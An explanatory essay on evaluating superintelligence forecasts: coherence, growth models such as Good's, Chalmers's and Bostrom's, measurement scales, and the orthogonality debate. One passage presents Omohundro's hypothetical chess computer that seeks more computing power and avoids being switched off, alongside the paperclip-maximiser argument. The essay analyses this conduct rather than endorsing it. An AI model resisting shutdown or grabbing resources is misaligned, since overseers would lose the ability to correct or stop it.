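# How to judge forecasts of superintelligence: coherence, growth models, analogies and expert opinion

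## What do forecasts of superintelligence claim, and how can they be judged before the event?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. No such system exists yet, but researchers, company heads and critics make forecasts about it. Some expect it within two years, and some expect it to follow quickly once AI systems can do AI research. Others hope governments can delay it by treaty, or think the case for it is weak.

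The idea behind most of these forecasts is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability,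 they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. Whether the explosion follows depends on steps that Good left unstated.

Later writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the process Good had in mind, in which AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems, over repeated rounds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies the term whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and even when the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is a narrower concept, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. A company whose AI helps write the code for its next model already meets Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement, but it may never set off an intelligence explosion.

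A timeline is a forecast of when a given AI capability will arrive. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasted months or years, according to the philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. A timeline doesn't settle how fast takeoff will be, so someone can expect human-level AI next year and still expect takeoff to last decades.

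Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his timeline. It is hardly evidence against his claim about what such a machine would set off, which remains untested. Forecasts whose dates are still ahead cannot be checked even that far. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that nobody has built the machine these predictions concern and no detailed plans for it exist, so the usual cycle of hypothesis, prediction and test is hard to apply. Readers can still examine whether the parts of a forecast fit together and how much evidence supports them.

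### Four kinds of prediction

How to judge a forecast depends on what kind of claim it makes. Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. By falsifiable, they mean that someone who believes the statement would expect different outcomes from someone who doesn't. They sort predictions into four groups, which they admit overlap: timelines and outcomes, scenarios, plans, and a looser group of "issues and metastatements" that includes claims about the whole field.

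Timelines are the familiar kind of forecast. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to Bostrom's superintelligence. Until the outcome is known, one can ask whether the milestone is defined clearly enough to tell if it has been reached, what trend or model produced the date, how the forecasters have done before, and when they made the forecast. The last question matters here because the forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group whose model had pointed to 2034 for superintelligence only eleven months earlier, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*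 (2026). They name a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as the biggest single reason for their latest change of mind, so the new timeline depends heavily on their reading of that report.

Armstrong and colleagues define a scenario as a conditional forecast: if certain conditions hold, certain outcomes follow. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made both a timeline forecast and a conditional one. They claimed a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and, separately, a good chance that human-level AI, if it came about, would lead to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion. The conditional claim has no date, so it could still hold if human-level AI took until 2150 and the timeline failed. Testing the conditional claim means asking whether an intelligence explosion would be likely once human-level AI existed, and the relevant evidence is about how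 AI research responds to more and better researchers. Lifland and colleagues cite a recent forecast of this form, a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson that yields superintelligence in around a year if a "software-only singularity" occurs, that is, if better software alone can keep the acceleration going.

In ordinary use, a scenario is a detailed story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote one, *AI 2027*, because they found claims about the future "frustratingly vague", and they accepted that being concrete meant depicting one of many possible futures. Muehlhauser and Salamon had declined to tell such stories because a long chain of probable steps is improbable as a whole. The two positions are compatible. A story can show how one development might lead to another, and readers can object to any link in it, but nobody should expect the whole story to come true.

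Plans are conditional too, but the condition is that somebody carries them out. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the core of the plan as a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions, which would allow a decade for work on making the technology safe. If the governments never sign, we won't learn whether the deal would have worked. The plan can still be judged by whether its steps would reach the goal and whether the parties could take them, including whether each could check on the other. A plan usually assumes a timeline as well, and that can be judged too. This one assumes superintelligence in 2030 if nobody acts, but four months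 later the same group was giving roughly even odds to something very similar before 2028, so a plan that needs several years to take effect may not have enough time.

Statements about the whole field are the most varied group. One example is Ord's proof about models of recursive self-improvement. Some of these models contain a singularity, a point in finite time at which the modelled quantity grows without limit. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time, the time one round of the improvement loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. The result gives no date, but it constrains every forecast that relies on a model of that type. Testing it means checking the mathematics and then how well the model's quantities match anything in a laboratory.

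Other claims of this kind turn out to be weaker once we work out what they rule out. Armstrong and colleagues discuss an argument by Bruce Edmonds that there is no universal intelligence, meaning one that outperforms every other in every circumstance. This does not rule out a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, which would be enough for superintelligence. Claims about the forecasters themselves need a different check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that nearly everyone had expected AI to move too slowly over the previous 18 months. That claim can be tested by collecting the forecasts and scoring them.

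### Coherence and support

Any forecast can go wrong in two separate ways, by being incoherent or by lacking support. It is coherent if its parts can all be true together and its probabilities obey the rules of probability. It has support to the extent that evidence and argument make it more likely than the alternatives.

Suppose a forecaster assumes that an AI will take one year to build its successor, that the successor will take half a year to build the next system, and that the time will keep halving. The total, 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds two years, so an endless series of better machines fits into that span. The arithmetic is correct and the assumptions are consistent, but the forecaster has given no reason to expect the halving. Assuming that every generation takes a full year gives an equally coherent forecast, with only two new systems in two years, so we can't use coherence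 to choose between them.

A forecaster can cite good evidence and still make claims that contradict each other. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Suppose a forecaster cites this accurately and concludes that by the end of 2027 AI will do all AI research, at a pace no human team could match, but later adds that human researchers will continue to set the pace through 2028. The evidence is relevant to each claim, but it cannot support both together because they cannot both be true. The forecaster has to give one up before anyone can say what the evidence shows.

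Coherence has three forms. Logical coherence means that the claims in a forecast can all be true at once. Probabilistic coherence means that its numbers follow the rules of probability, so that a sequence of events is never given a higher probability than any one of its steps. Explanatory coherence means that the claims are not only consistent but also give reasons for one another.

The last form is attractive and rather dangerous. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) study safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They assess a case's internal coherence separately from its "tethering" to evidence, and they warn of "pathological coherence", where a case is consistent because somebody has left out inconvenient facts. Their warning signs include expert dissent that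 has been glossed over, and doubts acknowledged in one place but neutralised everywhere else. They also tried their method on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. They found that where uncertainty is that high, structural and theoretical arguments may replace direct measurement, and that these arguments also need tethering to evidence. The same applies to most forecasts of superintelligence, bold or sceptical.

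Good described reasoning as logic plus probability, and held that a rational person considers both the initial probability of a hypothesis and the weight of evidence for it. The weight measures how strongly an observation supports the hypothesis. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The same ratio can compare two rival models. In August 2026 the fastest forecast from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying a factor of 1.7. If a rival model had given the event a 20 percent chance, the observation would favour the rival by more than five to one, assuming that METR's estimate and their reading of it are right. The rival could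 still be the less probable of the two if it had been very improbable to begin with.

### What a forecast has to state

None of this can start until the forecast has definite content. Armstrong and colleagues mention a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which has a perfectly clear date and leaves the reader to work out what would count as an Omega point. Thorstad, following Ammon Eden and colleagues, requires a singularity hypothesis to specify a quantity, to claim that its growth will accelerate, and to claim that this growth leads to a discontinuity in human history. For forecasts of superintelligence in general the list needs to be slightly longer:

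1. the quantity that grows;
2. the pattern of its growth;
3. the end point;
4. the date, or the condition under which the forecast applies;
5. the probability.

It is easy to confuse growth in intelligence with growth in some other quantity. Some recent economic models track how efficiently AI systems use their computers, and Ord remarks that the supply of AI labour explodes in such a model, which is not the same as intelligence exploding. The word "accelerating" also covers very different patterns of growth, since quantities that all accelerate in absolute terms can take very different times to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad works out that this takes almost 350 years for a quantity growing by 2 percent a year and twenty years for one that doubles every two years. In Bostrom's model it takes 17.9 months.

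Forecasts differ just as much in their end points. David Chalmers, another philosopher, considered a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that people may be counting down to a system with some particular capability, to the moment AI takes over AI research, to the point after which human decisions no longer matter, or to everyone's death. Real disagreements become visible when forecasters use the same milestone. Lifland and colleagues think it likely that in 2027 there will be an AI researcher good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human team working without AI. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent.

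Forecasts need to give probabilities as well as dates. Many readers took *AI 2027* to predict the decisive events for 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were somewhat later. A single forecast can consistently include both figures. Sceptics need to give numbers too. Thorstad's advice to place "low credence" in the singularity hypothesis could mean one chance in five or one in ten thousand, and these call for very different precautions.

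Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said at a conference in October 2026 that superintelligent AI could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. His remark can be compared with two of the forecasts above.

| | Good, 1965 | Turner, October 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | ability in all intellectual activities | AI capabilities, which are "spiky" | ability at professional tasks |
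| Pattern | an "explosion", at no stated rate | rapid but uneven | accelerating, now 1.7 times the historical pace because of AI |
| End point | a machine far beyond any human | "superintelligent", with no agreed threshold | better than top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Date or condition | by the end of the twentieth century | October 2027 to April 2028 | before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
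| Probability | above 50 percent | "could" | 35 to 65 percent |

Turner's sentence could be completed to say that, if no government or company deliberately slows AI development, there is a 25 percent probability that by the end of April 2028 the best AI system will outperform leading human experts on at least 95 percent of a published list of cognitive tasks, after its general test score has risen by more in each quarter than in the one before. The 25 percent, the 95 percent and the rising score are invented for this example, and Turner might reject them all. Armstrong and colleagues expect that an author may disown a prediction that someone else extracts. The person extracting it should look for the most reasonable falsifiable version, neither the weakest nor the most alarming.

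The new sentence is much easier to refute than the old one. "Could be" is compatible with almost any outcome, and two people who agree with it may have probabilities of 5 percent and 60 percent in mind. The remaining difficulty is choosing the list of tasks. Turner said at the same event that AI systems are "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but still fall short on aspects of common sense. Someone who drew up the list mainly from mathematics could therefore claim that the forecast has already come true.

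## Does the forecast mean the same thing by "intelligence" throughout?

A published list of tasks would fix the meaning of "superintelligent" in Turner's one sentence. But most forecasts rest on a longer argument, and a word can change its meaning between steps. Philosophers call this equivocation. An example is the argument that every law has a lawmaker and gravity is a law, so gravity must have a lawmaker. Each premise is plausible by itself, but the first is about rules that people enact and the second is about a regularity in nature. If we replace "law" with "statute" in the first premise and "regularity" in the second, the conclusion no longer follows.

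The meaning of "intelligence" can shift in the same way, because people use the word both for the broad competence of an educated adult and for skill at reaching a particular goal. Readers can check for this by replacing the word with a definition wherever it occurs and seeing whether the same definition works at every step.

### Two meanings in the argument for danger

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, applied this check to an argument that often accompanies forecasts of superintelligence. They reconstructed it with two premises:

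1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. Bostrom called the premise about goals the orthogonality thesis. If we draw intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes, every point on the graph is a possible system, so an extremely capable machine might have no goal except making more paperclips.

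Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The premise about control is true of general intelligence, which is the broad human kind and more of it. The premise about goals is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. When Bostrom introduced the thesis in 2012, he took intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning". Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, the thesis would hold only for that part of a superintelligent system's mind.

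One attempt to repair the argument takes "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises. But people can reflect on their goals and sometimes drop them, even on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. A system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same, so it is no longer obvious that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

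The word could also mean instrumental intelligence in both. A chess program finds excellent moves but has no information about the rest of the world, so it is not a threat to anyone. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes a threat because it works out that it would play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no risk of being switched off. To reach those conclusions, the computer has to look beyond the game and consider what else matters. Müller and Cannon see that ability as a mark of general intelligence, and they see no reason why a system with it would not also consider whether winning at chess was worth so much.

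In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He could think of no aspect of intelligence, including ethical reasoning, that would not serve some goal. A superintelligent game player could consider whether killing all humans is bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", it would reject the claim that it is, much as any intelligent system rejects the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

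The reply depends on an account of how a machine would revise its goals. A machine built to make paperclips, if it considered caring about ecosystems instead, could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping its current goal would nearly always produce more. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts its goal, and promises to make many more if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

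Häggström also concedes that he could be wrong, because there might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would then feel compelled to act on. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but he admits that part of his case is circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He therefore gives the Tall Order some probability, which lowers the estimated risk without removing it.

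The charge of equivocation seems answerable, then, if instrumental intelligence can be as broad as Häggström supposes. The remaining dispute is whether a system able to reason about anything would keep the goal it started with. Müller and Cannon see people revising their goals and infer that a greater intelligence would too, but Häggström thinks people drift between goals because they are confused about what they want, so human behaviour doesn't settle the dispute. The conclusion about risk doesn't require the full orthogonality thesis, only that some superintelligent system might keep a goal that is harmful to people. Müller and Cannon grant that they could be wrong somewhere, and that with so much at stake the risk deserves investigation.

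This exchange concerns whether superintelligence would be dangerous. A reader could accept everything in Müller and Cannon's paper and still expect superintelligence before 2028.

### Ranking systems and choosing a scale

A forecast that intelligence will grow, or explode, needs a measure of intelligence as well as a consistent definition. Ord notes that people don't agree on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, and that if they did, they would still have to decide what numbers to attach to the ranking.

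Ranking systems by overall intelligence is difficult because the order can depend on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in coping with unfamiliar situations, and another scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, the first leads by 65 to 62.5. If unfamiliar situations count double, the second leads by about 63 to 57. Some researchers would reject both calculations. François Chollet, for example, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, so by his definition a system that needs vastly more data to reach a higher score may be less intelligent.

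Such disagreements lead people to opposite conclusions about much the same AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Davos in January that existing systems were "nowhere near" artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI with the breadth of a human mind. But Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues concluded in a *Nature* commentary, quoted in Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that by reasonable standards generally intelligent systems already existed.

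Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids much of this problem. If one system beats another in every domain, it ranks higher however the domains are weighted, and Bostrom's "virtually all domains" comes close to that condition. The definition is less useful for the period before superintelligence, when systems are ahead of people in some domains and behind in others. Any claim about how fast "intelligence" is rising during that period depends on how someone has chosen to weight the domains.

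Ord illustrates the difficulty about numbers with chess, where the ranking itself is fairly uncontroversial. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings corresponds to the odds that one player beats the other. On the usual scale a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and then gains 100 points a year. Leaving draws aside, its progress looks like this:

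| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo lead grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially, by about 78 percent a year, and the share of games won rises quickly at first and then hardly at all. All three columns describe the same program playing the same games, so a bold forecaster could cite the odds, a sceptic could cite the share of games won, and both would be accurate. Ord sees no agreement on which measure of AI progress is the natural one, or on whether a natural one exists.

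Some conclusions don't depend on the scale, such as which of two programs is stronger, or the date on which a program first beats a particular human champion. Ord adds that if two measures are related so that neither can grow without limit unless the other does too, a singularity in one implies a singularity in the other at the same date. A quantity and its logarithm are related in this way, so switching between Elo and odds can neither create nor remove a singularity. But growth can be faster than exponential on one scale and not on the other. If the Elo lead grew with the square of time, the odds would grow faster than any exponential, while the Elo lead would not.

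### When the infinity is in the measure

Whether progress looks like a singularity can depend on the measure, because odds can rise without limit while a percentage stops at 100. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 percent of its one-hour tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its mean time between failures is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine and infinite after ten. On this measure the system has gone through a singularity, even though its reliability rose steadily from 90 to 100 percent, which is impressive but not mysterious.

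For such cases, Ord borrows a distinction from physics between singularities that can be removed by changing coordinates and those that cannot. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was removable, unlike the one at the centre. An infinite mean time between failures is removable, like the singularity at the event horizon.

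METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, is the length of task that an AI agent completes with 50 percent success, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. Ord points out that if the time horizon went to infinity, the system would have become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. It might still be poor at learning on the job or at original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A forecaster who extends the curve until it turns vertical and calls that date the arrival of superintelligence has switched from measuring reliability on these tasks to claiming a broader ability.

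Models that track computational efficiency instead of intelligence raise a different problem. In these models, the total amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the labour. If that labour goes into improving efficiency further, each gain can help produce the next, though whether progress accelerates depends on the growth equation. If it does accelerate, a company whose AI systems match a competent researcher might become a thousand times more efficient. It could then run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each would still be only as capable as a competent researcher.

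Ord treats these models as something like a lower bound, since the extra labour could also go towards making the systems more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited efficiency alone would yield a system better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a program can check automatically, and performance may level off on tasks without such a check.

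Defenders of the models can fairly reply that a vast workforce of fast, competent systems might qualify as a superintelligence, since it could do things that no individual can. Müller and Cannon mention that Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and such a workforce might be the collective kind. This reply is legitimate as long as the forecaster keeps to that meaning. It is a mistake to model a bigger workforce and then describe a mind that understands things no human researcher could.

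### The claim that superintelligence is incoherent

Some critics argue that "intelligence" cannot mean anything, because no algorithm is best at everything. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation in 1997. Similar theorems exist in machine learning. Suppose a program is given the labels of some items, each 0 or 1, and must predict the label of another item. If every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, then for each case in which the missing label is 1, there is an otherwise identical case in which it is 0. Any rule the program follows will therefore be right in exactly half the cases. Edmonds's argument against universal intelligence has the same structure.

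Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, used the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI as truly general intelligence. If a system with finite energy spreads it over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. They think human intelligence isn't general either, and that it seems general to us only because we can't perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer.

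The AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the co-authors, had already argued about this in public with Hassabis. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but maintained that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains never have enough of these, and so can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

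They are probably right on that point, but it does little to weaken forecasts of superintelligence. The no-free-lunch theorem averages performance equally over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), the result disappears once simpler problems count for more than complicated ones, and some algorithms then do better than others overall. The world has a great deal of structure, which is why science works. Humans outperform mice even though, averaged over all possible problems, they would do no better than chance. Likewise, a machine needs only to outperform humans to count as superintelligent.

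Goldfeder and colleagues propose that, instead of AGI, the goal should be AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do useful things humans cannot. A machine that reached this goal would at least come close to Bostrom's superintelligence, so the disagreement is small. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to get there sooner than general ones, which may be correct. But Bostrom's definition does not specify how a superintelligence works internally, so a collection of specialised systems could qualify. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), he denies that superintelligence needs "general" intelligence at all.

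The objection does impose one requirement, which is that forecasters state the range of tasks they have in mind. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that a claim that a system can learn in general always presupposes such a range, whether or not anyone states it. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises a separate worry, that transferring skill from one domain to others may be very hard in practice. That would slow progress towards superintelligence. Whether transfer is that hard is a question for experiments, since no theorem settles it.

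### Capability, deployment and transformation

Two forecasts that define "intelligence" the same way may still predict different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND whose text was drafted mostly by language models, distinguishes three such events. A capability exists when an AI system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. It is deployed when people use it in ordinary products and work. Transformation begins when the capability measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states.

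A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains took another two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming a similar delay for AI. Software spreads over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable system might also help deploy itself. The length of the delay between AGI and its effect on jobs is therefore a separate forecast that needs its own evidence.

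The forecast by Lifland and colleagues for the period before 2028 is about AI that is able to automate all white-collar work. If such a system exists in a laboratory in December 2027 and most office workers still have their jobs a year later, the forecast will have come true. Slow adoption today is therefore weak evidence against it. Anyone who infers mass unemployment in 2028 from the forecast has added a premise about deployment, and critics can reject that premise while accepting the date.

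The distinction also matters for policy. A system that can design a dangerous virus is a threat as soon as it exists, even if only its developers can use it, but employment policy can wait for signs of change in the labour market. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety measures to depend on what systems can do, and labour policy to depend on economic change.

Their own report shifts between two meanings of "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers. In its summary, the term means machines that outperform humans at every task. In a later chapter, it means systems that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A machine could meet the later standard but fail the one in the summary because it was still worse than the best surgeons, lawyers and mathematicians. A survey date for one standard is therefore little guide to the other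 without an estimate of the time between them.

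## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject a premise. Forecasters often leave some premises unstated, and critics may dispute those.

### The missing premise in Good's argument

The argument that Good made in 1965 comes to four lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity.
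2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Line 4 does not follow from line 3, although Good thought it "unquestionably" did. An explosion needs a long series of machines, each designing the next, and Ord notes that this repetition is only implicit in Good's text.

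An endless series of machines, each designing a more intelligent one, need not produce a machine far more intelligent than the first. If the first machine designs one that is 10 percent more intelligent on some agreed scale, the second achieves a gain of 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent, and the gains keep halving, no machine will ever be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first. If each gain were 10 percent instead, the 49th successor would be over a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. Reaching it would take about four years if each generation lasted a month, and almost a century if each lasted two years.

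So Good's argument needs a further premise, that each generation improves on the last by enough, and soon enough, to keep the process going. Yudkowsky calls this an open problem about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote the argument out so that opponents would have to say where they thought it failed:

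1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Chalmers defines superintelligence as a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is a higher bar than Bostrom's. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Every line of his argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

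The argument is valid, so the dispute is about the premises. Chalmers gives two arguments for human-level AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and the brain is a machine that someone will eventually be able to simulate. To get beyond human level, he relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but he notes that getting better at it would not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more exactly also stops helping after a point. But he counts machine learning as extendible, and that is how developers build today's leading AI systems.

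The third premise contains Good's reasoning with the gap filled. Chalmers assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first system more intelligent than its human creators exceeds them by δ, it can then design a successor that exceeds it by at least δ. The successor can do the same, and enough steps lead to superintelligence. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever or for every kind of machine, since a hundred steps within one type of system might be enough.

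Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that the gains might shrink towards a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each system has to be ahead of the last by at least δ. This is logically correct, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers agreed that his argument might depend largely on that thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

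He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher who surpasses all existing ones. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but few people would accept its conclusion. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can say that AI design differs in both respects, but they need evidence.

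Chalmers sorted the ways in which the process could fail, and gave his own view of each:

| Obstacle | How the explosion would fail | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, people cannot get past their own level, or returns diminish | Diminishing returns are the most serious of these |
| Correlation | The skill that improves itself, such as programming, does not bring other important skills with it | Open, but he expects enough skills to improve together |
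| Situational defeater | War, disaster, or a shortage of energy or money | Possible, though energy will probably last for many generations of AI |
| Motivational defeater | People or AI systems decide not to build successors, or stop others from doing so | The likeliest defeater |

A treaty such as the one in *AI 2040* would be a motivational defeater. If the treaty stopped an intelligence explosion, Chalmers's argument would still stand, because he only claims to show what happens when nobody prevents one.

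Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He points out that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of equivocating between intelligence and design ability, arguing that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design computers. Chalmers allows that his argument could be about design ability throughout, but Thorstad doubts that Turing's advantage in design was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything.

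Today's AI systems can help develop new ones. Ord mentions one that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and others that help write the code for new AI systems. These examples answer Thorstad's point about Turing's machines, but they don't show whether a system that is 10 percent better at design would build a successor that is 10 percent better again.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put the argument into a formula in 2014:

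Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The formula is true almost by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies how the two quantities will change.

In Bostrom's example, outside researchers apply constant effort and double the system's capacity every 18 months. This requires recalcitrance to fall in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that each further unit of intelligence takes half as much effort once the system is twice as capable. Eventually the system contributes as much as the researchers do, which Bostrom calls the crossover. From then on, its contribution rises with its intelligence while recalcitrance keeps falling. By Thorstad's account, the first doubling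 after the crossover takes 7.5 months, the gain reaches a factor of a thousand by 17.9 months, and the model reaches a singularity at 18 months.

The singularity comes from the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. If we change only that assumption and keep the rest of the example, the same formula gives very different results:

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold growth | Singularity |
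|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 17.9 months | at 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years | none |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 15.4 months | over 2,000 years | none |

The first doubling takes between 7 and 16 months in all three cases, so an observer who saw only that doubling might struggle to tell which case applied.

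Bostrom offered the example as an illustration and allowed that a slow takeoff was possible. But he said the 18-month doubling was roughly in line with history, citing advances in software and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since sustaining Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold rise in research effort. He adds that doubling a computer's transistors doesn't double its intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

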